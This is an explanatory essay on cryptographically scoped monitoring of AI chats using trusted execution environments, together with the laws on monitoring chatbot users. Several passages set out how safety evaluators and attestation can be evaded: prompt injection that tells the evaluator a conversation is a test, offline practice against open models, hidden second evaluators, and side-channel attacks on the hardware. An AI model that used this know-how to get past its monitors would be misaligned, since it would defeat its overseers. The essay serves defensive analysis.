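Neither the chemistry teacher nor the maker of her app can see the AI company's instructions to its evaluator. The company may say that the evaluator searches only for weapons and cyberattacks, and it may be telling the truth. But if the company also told the evaluator to look for political opinions, the app would work as before and nobody outside the company would notice.

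A contract can forbid this, but a customer who can't see the instructions can't tell whether the company is complying. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a 2026 workshop paper by Ben Penchas and two colleagues, proposes a technical check. The AI company and the customer both sign a description of what the evaluator may look for, and the evaluator runs on hardware that can prove which program it has loaded.

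### How attestation works

The operator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor meant to prevent this. The processor blocks other software, including the operating system, from accessing the TEE's memory, or encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, using keys that no software can read. An operator who copied the encrypted memory would get only scrambled text. However, Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the operator could still see which parts of memory the program uses.

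The teacher also needs to know which program is running inside the TEE, because that program could send her question to anyone. When the TEE starts, the processor therefore calculates a hash of the code it loads. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The processor puts this hash, called the measurement, in a report and signs the report with a secret key that belongs to that chip. Producing the signed report is called attestation.

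A report can also cover a particular answer, as Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explain. It then contains

*m* = Hash(code) and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*),

where *x* is the user's message and *r* is the answer. The user's device checks that the signature leads back to the TEE's maker, that *m* matches the hash of the published code, and that *d* matches the message and answer on the screen. To test these checks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of an evaluator's code, altered the report and altered the answer, 210 attempts in all. The checks caught every one. These were simple attacks, but they are the ones a careless or mildly dishonest company would be likeliest to try.

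Before it sends any of a private conversation, the device makes its checks and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. It also sends a fresh random number for the report to include, so that the operator can't reuse an old report. These steps don't prove that the program is harmless, so somebody still has to read the published code.

### A plan that both sides sign

Slightly earlier, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggested using a language model as a neutral go-between. A regulator and a business could agree on a model, a prompt and two permitted answers, "YES" and "NO". The model would then inspect the business's systems for badly protected personal data without showing those systems to the regulator. Cryptographers can already compute some things on secret data, such as which of two people is richer, but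 their methods need an exact mathematical definition of the task, and nobody has one for deciding whether a conversation is about building a weapon.

*Auditor in a box*, a longer account by one of Penchas's co-authors, applies this idea to monitoring:

1. The AI company and its customer write a plan. It sets out which questions the company may ask about the conversations, which open model will answer them and what form the answers may take. The plan includes every prompt and line of code, and changing it requires both signatures.
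2. The TEE creates a public key that encrypts text and a private key that decrypts it. Only the same program on the same chip can recover the private key.
3. The AI company encrypts each conversation with the public key and stores only the encrypted version.
4. When the company wants to search the conversations, it submits a question. An input filter, which is itself a language model, compares the question with the agreed policy and rejects it if it is out of scope.
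5. If the question passes, the TEE decrypts the conversations and the open model answers it.
6. An output filter looks for personal details and groups that are too small, then checks the result against the policy. Only then does the result leave the TEE.

The TEE can read many stored conversations together, so the evaluator can find misuse spread over several requests. The post calls the arrangement "ZDR-lite" because, unlike true zero data retention, it keeps the text. The commercial systems that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 also restrict who can read stored text, but they don't give the customer a veto over the evaluator's instructions.

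The output filter can be ordinary code that lets through only a single yes or no, which is one bit. Even if someone tricks the model into writing out a whole conversation, the code discards everything else. But one bit may be all that a government wants, for example to learn whether a user supports the opposition. The output filter protects the text of the conversations, but only the input filter stops the company from asking about politics.

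### A permitted question and a refused one

In an example that comes with the prototype, a user uploads her chats and an invented company, OpenBrain, is allowed to ask what percentage are about work and what percentage are personal. Suppose she uploads 40 chats. The input filter approves the question, and the model classifies 28 chats as work and 12 as personal. The output filter finds no names or quotations and confirms that each group contains at least three chats. OpenBrain then learns that 70% of the chats are about work and 30% are personal, but not that one of the personal chats was about a divorce.

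Suppose OpenBrain then asks what percentage of the chats support the opposition party. The chats, the model and the form of the answer are the same as before. But the policy covers only work and personal use, so the input filter should reject the question before the model reads any chats, and a log records the attempt.

### Appealing against a flag that nobody can inspect

If the evaluator flags a conversation, the AI company can't read it to see whether the flag is a mistake. *Auditor in a box* therefore leaves it to the flagged party to prove any mistake within a set time.

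One way to appeal a flag is to correct the data and run the check again, for instance if a typing error caused the flag. Another is to propose a second question that would resolve the matter. If the evaluator flagged a company for apparently discussing a public figure, the question could be whether the name belongs to one of the company's own products. Both kinds of appeal run inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) under signed prompts, so that neither side can use an appeal to extract text or widen the search.

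A dishonest user could keep editing a conversation until it passed. To discourage this, the system records every rejected question, every appeal and every rejected appeal in a public ledger that nobody can edit. When an appeal succeeds, a model adds a short explanation, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Someone probing for weaknesses would have many failures on record, while an honest user would have an occasional correction.

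The post is too optimistic in claiming that this process can settle "basically any dispute" and that designers can therefore make the evaluator more sensitive. A company can probably produce a document showing that a name belongs to a product, but a novelist whose plot resembles a real plan may have only her word as evidence. A more sensitive evaluator would also wrongly flag more users, who would then have to prove their innocence.

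### What the prototype demonstrates

The team's free software runs the whole protocol in a real TEE, which demonstrates that the parts work together. The TEE is rented from Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services. The team has published the program and its expected measurement, so outsiders can check that the running version is the published one.

The prototype does not yet protect anyone's data. According to the post, anyone can sign in as either party and see what both have submitted, and a restart may erase everything. Nobody with a real motive to break the system has tried. The post gives no error rate for the input filter. Customers would need that figure most, because a filter that admitted one in 20 improper questions would only slow down a determined company.

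### Attacks on the hardware

Engineers designed TEEs mainly to keep out other software. Someone with physical access to the machine, which may include the AI company if it owns the hardware, can also attach a device to the connection between the processor and its memory to extract keys. Gloria Z also describes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a chip's behaviour or induce errors that reveal them. The Plundervolt attack, for instance, changes the processor's voltage to cause errors that leak keys. Manufacturers can patch many of these weaknesses, but researchers keep finding new ones.

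*Auditor in a box* accepts that the protocol can't be more secure than the hardware, but argues that people need different levels of security. Two users who both trust Amazon could run the system on Amazon's computers, whereas the United States and China would need far stronger guarantees. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify international AI agreements also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. The hardware is probably good enough for a bank that wants to limit what its AI supplier searches for, because tampering with a chip is much harder than quietly editing a prompt and would be difficult to explain if discovered.

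Users also have to trust the chip's maker, because anyone who controlled the maker's signing keys could produce a valid report for any program, even without the chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same check on several makers' hardware. It notes that this makes results harder to forge but conversations easier to steal, because a thief needs to break only one TEE. Suppose that three TEEs each have an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that someone breaks all three and forges every report is 0.05³, or about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one leaks the text is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

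Customers may also have to trust the cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says they often rely on the provider's own service to verify the chip's report, and calls Microsoft's service a "proprietary black box". The author works at Ritual, which also uses TEEs, and says the same criticisms apply there.

If a program reads its settings from a file that the measurement doesn't cover, the operator can change the program's behaviour without attacking the chip or changing the measurement. In an evaluator, the most important setting is the prompt. Gloria Z considers omissions from the measurement perhaps the most likely failure and cites a security firm's audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which found that they caused weaknesses.

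### Fooling the evaluator

A fraudster could add a line to his messages telling the evaluator that the conversation is a harmless test, a technique called prompt injection. If the evaluator is an open model, the customer can inspect it, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that attackers can also practise on it offline.

*Auditor in a box* proposes two main defences against injections. First, the plan can list several models and choose one at random for each run. If an injection fooled two of five models, it would work only 40% of the time. This helps, though models often share weaknesses. Second, each side can add a secret filter that looks for injections. Attackers can't practise against the filter because they never see it. The post argues that most attackers will not try once they risk being caught and sued.

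The secret filters bring back the original problem, because customers can't see what some of the company's software is looking for. If a filter reported an "injection" whenever somebody criticised the government, it would reveal users' politics one bit at a time. The post recommends giving these filters read-only access and very small outputs, which would stop them from copying out whole conversations but not from sending that one bit. Customers could appeal against false alarms, and might eventually notice that the alarms all concerned politics.

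### A vague plan, and who signs it

Attestation can prove that the evaluator uses the agreed words, but not that the words are clear. A plan that permits searches for "extremism" would let the company look for almost any kind of protester. Weng and colleagues' tests showed that stricter wording can change many verdicts even if the policy covers the same risks.

The post compares agreeing on a plan to drafting a contract, in which one side writes, the other edits and both negotiate. It suggests software that would show both sides how a prompt behaves on sample conversations. This seems the most useful remedy, since a customer could run the plan on 100 ordinary political conversations before signing and see how many it flags.

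A bank has lawyers to negotiate a plan, but the teacher would have to accept whatever plan came with her app. The person who signs the plan may also have interests that conflict with the user's. An employer, for example, might approve a search for staff who talk about forming a union, and the TEE would run that search as approved. A government could also write a plan and require every AI company to sign it. Proof that monitoring is narrow might make people more willing to accept compulsory monitoring, which a later government could widen.

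Publishing the plans would help somewhat. Users couldn't veto a change, but journalists could read the new version, and the company could widen the search in secret only by running an evaluator that differed from the published plans.

### How much can a yes or no reveal?

A company that can ask many yes-or-no questions can learn a great deal. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, deals with this in a similar system, where a model answers an outsider's questions about private computer code. The most that the answers can reveal, in bits, is

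*K* × log₂(*A*),

where *K* is the number of questions and *A* is the number of possible answers. Rowstron allows about 40 questions and four answers (true, false, unsure and error), so each answer carries at most two bits and a session reveals at most 80.

Eighty bits are too few to hold a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a program, but they can hold facts about people, which are much smaller. Twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one person in a million, because each answer can halve the number of candidates and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Eighty bits would be enough to identify four people this way, or to record whether each of 80 known people supports the government.

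The limit in Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring applies to each run, so a company that ran the evaluator every hour could collect 8,760 bits a year at one bit per run. If the plan forbids questions about individuals, the input filter should reject them. The plan should also cap the total number of answers, because a filter that judges each question separately could miss a series of harmless-looking questions that together identify someone.

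### A second evaluator outside the TEE

In an ordinary service, the AI company has the readable text of each conversation before it encrypts the log. A company that wanted to cheat could send a copy to another evaluator, with any instructions it liked, without attacking the TEE or evading the filters. Every report from the TEE would still be genuine.

*Auditor in a box* acknowledges that the TEE proves the agreed check is running but doesn't prove that nothing else is going on. The post therefore proposes giving an independent auditor access to the company's systems and having the auditor return regularly. This is sensible, but users would then have to trust both the auditor and the company's conduct between visits.

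Running the main model in a TEE too would solve more of the problem, because the company would never have the text in readable form. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already run AI services designed this way. The user's device checks the attestation before it sends a message. An evaluator could run inside the same protected system and pass flagged messages to another evaluator, as Gloria Z suggests, so that no employee had to read them. Anyone who inspected the published code could then see every evaluator that reads the conversation.

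This would have helped the teacher, but the largest models need many chips, and companies are reluctant to publish the code that runs them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), businesses that rent models through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock can't yet get this protection through the services' APIs, although both companies sell TEEs for other purposes.

### Proving that a test or a safeguard ran

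In Attestable Audits, a model's developer and an auditor send the encrypted model and an encrypted safety test to a trusted execution environment (TEE), so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log. When a user later talks to a model in a TEE, her device can check that it is the model that earned the score. Schnabl and colleagues tested chatbots, but an auditor could use the same method to publish an evaluator's false positive rate without revealing the test questions.

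Proof-of-Guardrail addresses cases where developers advertise an evaluator but don't run it. In its system, each answer comes with proof that a particular published evaluator checked it. The developer can still read the conversation, so this doesn't limit surveillance. It also doesn't prove that the answer is safe, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as "proof of safety". In their test, the evaluator Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe items, and a malicious developer could practise getting past the evaluator.

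### What the protection costs

TEEs used to be too slow for large models, but they no longer are. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with TEE protection on and off. With well-configured software, the protection reduced throughput by about 1–3%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured somewhat larger losses on older hardware.

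| Test | Hardware | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | Nvidia B200 graphics processors | About 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | Nvidia B200 graphics processors | 30–40% less output |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100 graphics processors | 4–8% less output |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Intel processors | Under 10% less output, under 20% more delay |
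| Jin and colleagues | Amazon server without a graphics processor | 25–38% more delay |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Amazon server without a graphics processor | 2.2 times the price |

The B200 graphics processor runs calculations at almost full speed in protected mode. The delay comes from encrypting data sent between chips. Sending the processor one command took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, and standard software sends many commands. Bundling them removes most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small delay, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection works.

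Schnabl and colleagues' system was much more expensive because it ran without a graphics processor. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without a TEE, and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the TEE.

Attestation adds little time. Jin and colleagues' system produced a report in about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five thousandths of a second.

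The main expense of Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring would be the evaluator rather than the TEE. The sample plan uses Gemma 4 31B, which is much larger than most evaluators. A probe would be cheaper, but it can't run inside the TEE unless the main model also runs there or the company sends the activations to the TEE. A cascade inside the TEE would also save money, but both sides would first have to sign the instructions for every evaluator in it.

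## Which laws limit monitoring, and which require it?

A signed plan protects only customers with enough bargaining power to negotiate one, and the chemistry teacher has none. The law could limit monitoring for all users, but several newer laws effectively require it. They require chatbots to respond when a user mentions suicide or violence, and a company can't comply without checking what users type.

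### A safety score on a French teacher's account

Suppose the teacher lives in France and asks her question about poisonous gases through her own chatbot account. An evaluator scores it 0.4 for chemical weapons, and the AI company keeps the score for seven years, the longest Anthropic allows for scores of flagged chats. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies even if the company has deleted the chat, because it can still link the score to her.

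Under Article 6, the company needs a legal basis for keeping the score. Consent would be a poor basis, since an attacker could refuse it. The most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires that the company has a genuine interest, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the user's interests and rights do not outweigh it. Keeping weapons designers off the service should qualify. Helping the police is harder to justify on this basis. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that sharing data with the police to prevent and detect crime is not, in principle, a private company's legitimate interest, though a legal duty to share the data can provide a basis.

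Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveal political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. A label such as "opposition supporter" would therefore almost always be unlawful without the user's explicit consent. The same restriction applies to a well-meant label such as "suicidal", which is health data.

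Article 5 requires the company to state its purpose and not to use the score for an incompatible one. Comparing the score with the teacher's later requests to see whether she is planning an attack fits the original purpose, but selling the score to an insurer does not. Whether the company could use it to train a better evaluator is less clear, and would depend on how closely the purposes are connected, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards the company adds.

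The company must also keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The GDPR doesn't set a specific number of years. To defend keeping data for seven years, the company should be able to show that doing so lets it catch people in the later years whom it would otherwise have missed. If its threshold was 0.5, it would struggle to justify keeping a score of 0.4 at all. If a reviewer decided that a flag was wrong, the duty to keep data accurate would be a strong reason to remove it from the account.

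Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing one question probably doesn't have such an effect, but cutting the teacher off from a tool she needs for work might. A company can't necessarily avoid the article by having a person formally make the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding. The same reasoning could apply to reviewers who nearly always follow the evaluator. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the user's explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the user can demand that a person reconsider the decision and can contest the result.

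The company must also carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. In the assessment, the company describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out how to reduce the risks. Scoring millions of intimate conversations almost certainly requires one. The GDPR doesn't require the company to publish the assessment, so the document that would best explain the monitoring may remain private.

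Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned "social scoring", which means using AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits if the rating leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Suspending an account for repeated weapons requests should not violate the ban. A landlord turning the teacher away because of her chatbot score would be close to what lawmakers meant to ban.

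### Can a government order a company to monitor everyone?

Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, prohibits governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor what users transmit or store. It does not prohibit companies from monitoring by choice. Under Article 7, companies that search for illegal content in good faith do not lose their exemption from liability merely for doing so.

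It is uncertain whether Article 8 of the DSA applies to chatbots. The article covers "intermediary services", including hosting, which means storing information that users provide, at their request. Saving a chat history looks like hosting, but the company's own model writes half of each conversation, and a company that writes text is not just an intermediary. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and the text doesn't mention chatbots.

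If a chatbot is a hosting service, its users benefit because a government can't order its maker to search every chat. The drawback for users is that Article 18 requires the maker to inform the authorities promptly if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The maker would then also have the legal duty that the Meta ruling requires. A reviewer who has read a threat clearly knows of it, but it is less clear whether a company "becomes aware" when only its evaluator has processed the message. This matters a great deal because evaluators produce so many false flags.

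If a chatbot is not a hosting service, neither rule applies. Its users would then lose the clearest prohibition on an EU country ordering the chatbot's maker to search every chat, though the country would still have to respect the rights to privacy and free expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Scanning private messages

The EU has struggled to agree even on voluntary scanning for child abuse material, let alone a duty to scan. EU law protects the confidentiality of messages between people, so messaging services need an exception to scan them. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains that the temporary exception expired on 3 April 2026, leaving the services without a specific legal basis for scanning.

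The European Parliament had earlier supported an extension only until August 2027, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. It wanted to limit scanning to known images and reported material. That would have ruled out classifiers that look for new images or suspicious conversations. These classifiers make more mistakes than matching against known images does.

The exception that governments approved on 23 July lasts until 3 April 2028. It is voluntary and, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), excludes end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. B.T.'s *EU forlænger ordning med scanning af beskeder for overgrebsmateriale* (2026) reports that most members of the Parliament who voted on 9 July opposed the extension, but stopping it required at least 360 votes, and they fell short.

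Negotiators have not agreed on permanent rules. A sixth round of talks, on 29 September, ended without a deal on scanning private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). The Parliament insists that services may monitor only targeted users, and only with a judge's permission. The European Commission and the national governments disagree. On 26 November, Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reported talk of bypassing the Parliament's negotiators.

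These rules concern messages between people, so they probably don't cover conversations with an AI model. But if the EU wrote rules for searching those conversations, it would have to choose between the same two approaches. The Parliament's version would require suspicion before a search, whereas an evaluator searches everyone to find out whom to suspect.

### Monitoring at work

An employer that searches what staff type into a chatbot must comply with the GDPR and with national employment law. The AI Act classes AI systems meant to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers as high-risk and adds rules for them. That description probably covers an evaluator that scores staff for "unethical behavior", but probably not one that stops them from pasting in passwords.

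Employers that use a high-risk system must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

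Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its maker, such as testing, documentation and risk management. An evaluator's policy is easy to rewrite, so an employer that told a general evaluator to find disloyal staff could take on these duties without expecting to, at least after December 2027.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as based on biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban does not cover an evaluator that uses only the words of a message to infer that an employee is angry or depressed.

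### What US law lets the police obtain

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so it does not stop an AI company from reading its users' chats. For a long time it also did little to stop the police from getting records that companies held. Under the third-party doctrine, people who give information to a business lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

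*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The police had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone, about 100 points a day, without a warrant. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they generally needed one. It reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about a person's life and that a phone produces them automatically, without any real choice by its owner.

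Chats reveal at least as much as location records do, but a prosecutor could argue that they deserve less protection because people choose what to tell a chatbot. Email is a better comparison, because people also type it deliberately and leave it on a company's servers. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the police need a warrant to read email. Courts will probably treat chats the same way, but the Supreme Court has not decided the matter. OpenAI already asks for a warrant before it hands over content.

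The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what some online services may disclose voluntarily, but permits disclosure if the service believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury. Congress wrote the law for email and remote data processing, and it is unclear how far it covers chatbots. One of its protections applies only if the service has no authority to access the content for purposes other than storing or processing it for the customer. An AI company that also uses chats to improve its models may fall outside that protection, which would leave users relying on the company's promises.

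### When a company searches first

The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a search that a private company makes on its own initiative, even if the company then tells the police what it found. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed government agents to repeat a search that a delivery firm's employees had already made of a damaged parcel. But the police may not go significantly further than the private search without a warrant.

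Courts disagree about what this means when software made the search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system had matched a user's files to known abuse images, but no employee had opened them. A federal appeals court held that officers needed a warrant to open them, because the police would learn more than Google knew. Another appeals court had allowed such a search a year earlier, in *United States v. Miller* (not the bank records case of the same name).

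The argument for requiring a warrant is stronger for an evaluator's flag than for a file match. A matched file is a copy of one that somebody has already examined, while a flag is a guess about text that perhaps nobody has read. If an employee reads the chat before reporting it, the police can read the same passage without exceeding the company's search. Human review protects users from mistaken reports, but it also makes it easier for the police to read their words without a warrant.

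If the government makes a company search its users' chats, courts may treat the company as the government's agent, and scanning everybody's chats without a warrant would then probably be unconstitutional. This helps explain why the federal law on child abuse material expressly does not require any company to monitor users or search for such material. A company that knows of apparent abuse material must still report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the report's contents for a year. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first wilful failure to report.

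A company could in theory avoid the duty by never looking, though OpenAI's many reports show that it looks anyway.

### Laws that need an evaluator

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Customer service bots are exempt. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the chatbot must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York has required protocols for detecting such thoughts since November 2025.

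Something has to read each message to notice that a user is in danger, although neither law uses the word "evaluator". From July 2027, the California law requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they made, without any information that identifies users, so an evaluator could show a helpline number and add one to a counter without recording who the user was. Operators may keep more than that, because users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a company without records would find it hard to prove what its chatbot did.

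More such laws are likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills introduced in US states that year. No general federal law requires an AI company to report a user who threatens violence, but liability could have much the same effect. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Florida's attorney general is seeking heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Such fines would give companies a good reason to watch their users more closely, even though the proposal is about what the chatbot does.

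### Canada's bill after Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting led to calls for Canada to make AI companies report dangerous users. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told the radio station 620 CKRM that such a law was possible but that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". She told the business news site The Logic that the government would have to define the threshold for reporting very narrowly.

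The government introduced a bill in June. The version in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) stops short of a duty to report threats, but several of its sections bear on monitoring:

| Section | What it provides | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No duty to search proactively for "harmful content" | Limits monitoring |
| 17 | The regulator must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the police | Encourages reports |
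| 25 | Companies must keep the records needed to judge their compliance | May lengthen retention |
| 51 | A chatbot must interrupt a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and direct them to a crisis service | Requires checking every message |
| 58 | Companies must disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications | Makes reporting more visible |

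Section 12 gives users less protection than it appears to, because it disclaims only a duty to search for "harmful content". The bill defines that term as seven kinds of material, such as content that foments hatred or incites violence. An adult's statement that he wants to kill himself is not on the list, so the bill can still require a chatbot to detect it. The bill also exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot.

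Before the government published the bill, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued that identifying dangerous users would "almost inevitably require analysis of prompts" in private exchanges, which Canada's earlier online harms proposals had deliberately excluded (Geist, 2026). Section 51 supports his prediction, but the monitoring it involves is fairly mild because the chatbot can direct a user to a crisis line without telling anyone else.

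Section 17 would do more to change who learns about a user. Its guidelines concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, while OpenAI's test is "an imminent and credible risk". The Section 17 threshold is much lower, and a company that adopted it would report many more harmless people. The regulator must take privacy and free expression into account, so its guidelines could be narrower than the bill's wording.

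The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will encourage companies to pass private chats to the police without a judge's approval. The Centre, an advocacy group, somewhat overstates what the bill would do here. The guidelines set out when a company "should" notify the police, and a company with no criteria could satisfy section 58 by disclosing that it has none. The pressure would come mostly from publicity, because few companies would want to explain after another shooting why they had ignored official guidelines.

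Regulations could later create a firmer duty without a new law. Under section 52, chatbot companies must take "any measures" that regulations set out for dealing with users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Whoever writes the regulations could argue that notifying the police is such a measure. Parliament could settle the point now by excluding reports to the police from section 52 or by setting a threshold for them in the bill.

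The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, also warns that an approach built around reporting raises fundamental privacy questions. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists the protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. As in the United States, the more closely a law directs a company's search, the easier it is to argue that it counts as a government search.

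The bill is not yet law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left on 5 December and will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which ones pass.

### A privilege for conversations with AI

In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed that conversations with AI should have legal protection similar to that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. This protection, called privilege, prevents a court from forcing people to reveal what they said. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) notes that chats generally aren't privileged, and cites a Washington Post review that found AI chats in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes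 public.

The case for a privilege is that people ask chatbots the questions they would ask a professional, often because they can't afford one. The US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) because patients won't speak frankly if their words may be used against them. People who tell a chatbot the same things have the same reason to want them kept private.

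Opponents can reply that privileges belong to relationships in which the professional also has duties. A chatbot has no licence to lose for betraying a user, as a lawyer does for betraying a client. A broad privilege would also hide evidence of real crimes and help AI companies, which could cite it to resist requests for chat logs in lawsuits. People already tell chatbots a great deal without a privilege, which weakens the argument that they need one in order to speak.

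The comparison with therapists also supports some monitoring. Since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. A chatbot privilege modelled on the one for therapy would probably come with a similar duty, so the company would still have to monitor conversations for threats.

Monitoring can defeat a claim of confidentiality. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to the authorities. Even if a claim of privilege succeeded, it would only keep chats out of court, and an evaluator could still read them or a company suspend an account. A narrower rule seems more promising. It would keep chats about health or legal advice out of civil lawsuits but let the police obtain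 them with a warrant. This would protect a woman whose former husband wants her chats for a custody dispute, while hiding little from criminal investigators.

### What a company may do with the score, and what the user can learn

In the United States, the main limits on using a safety score are a company's own promises and varying state laws. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise as consumer deception. A company that sold scores to employers or landlords might become a "consumer reporting agency" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would require it to keep the scores accurate and let people dispute them. The Act would not apply to a company that used scores only to restrict its own service. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a federal bill to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems.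 A ban on sales would still let a company keep a label such as "suicidal" and act on it.

European law restricts further uses much more, but it leaves the hardest judgements to the company. No EU rule states how long a company may keep a safety score, how accurate an evaluator must be before its flag goes on an account, or whether the company may later use a flag that no person has checked against someone. Regulators and courts can answer these questions only when a case reaches them, and few users know they have a score to complain about.

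The French teacher can ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR, which should include the score. If software alone made a significant decision about her, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain clearly how it used the person's data, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the claim. National laws may also restrict access where it would hinder crime prevention. A company can reasonably refuse to tell an attacker which phrase led it to detect him, but an innocent user who is refused the same information can't correct the mistake.

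Californians have a weaker version of these rights. State law counts inferences about a consumer as personal information, and the state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose them on request, including inferences the businesses made themselves. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, but not the loss of a chatbot account.

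Neither the GDPR nor California's privacy law requires a company to tell a user each time an evaluator flags her. If the teacher got her answer as usual, she would have no reason to ask for her score. If she asked later, the chat that would explain it might be gone.

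## What should an audit of monitoring check?

Users who don't know that an evaluator has flagged them can't complain, so someone else has to check the evaluator for them. An independent auditor could do this for all users at once if given access to the evaluator, its instructions and the company's records.

The auditor should check for over-restriction, where the company blocks or punishes legitimate use, and intrusion, where it reads, keeps or shares more than its purpose requires.

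### Why one test can't find both failures

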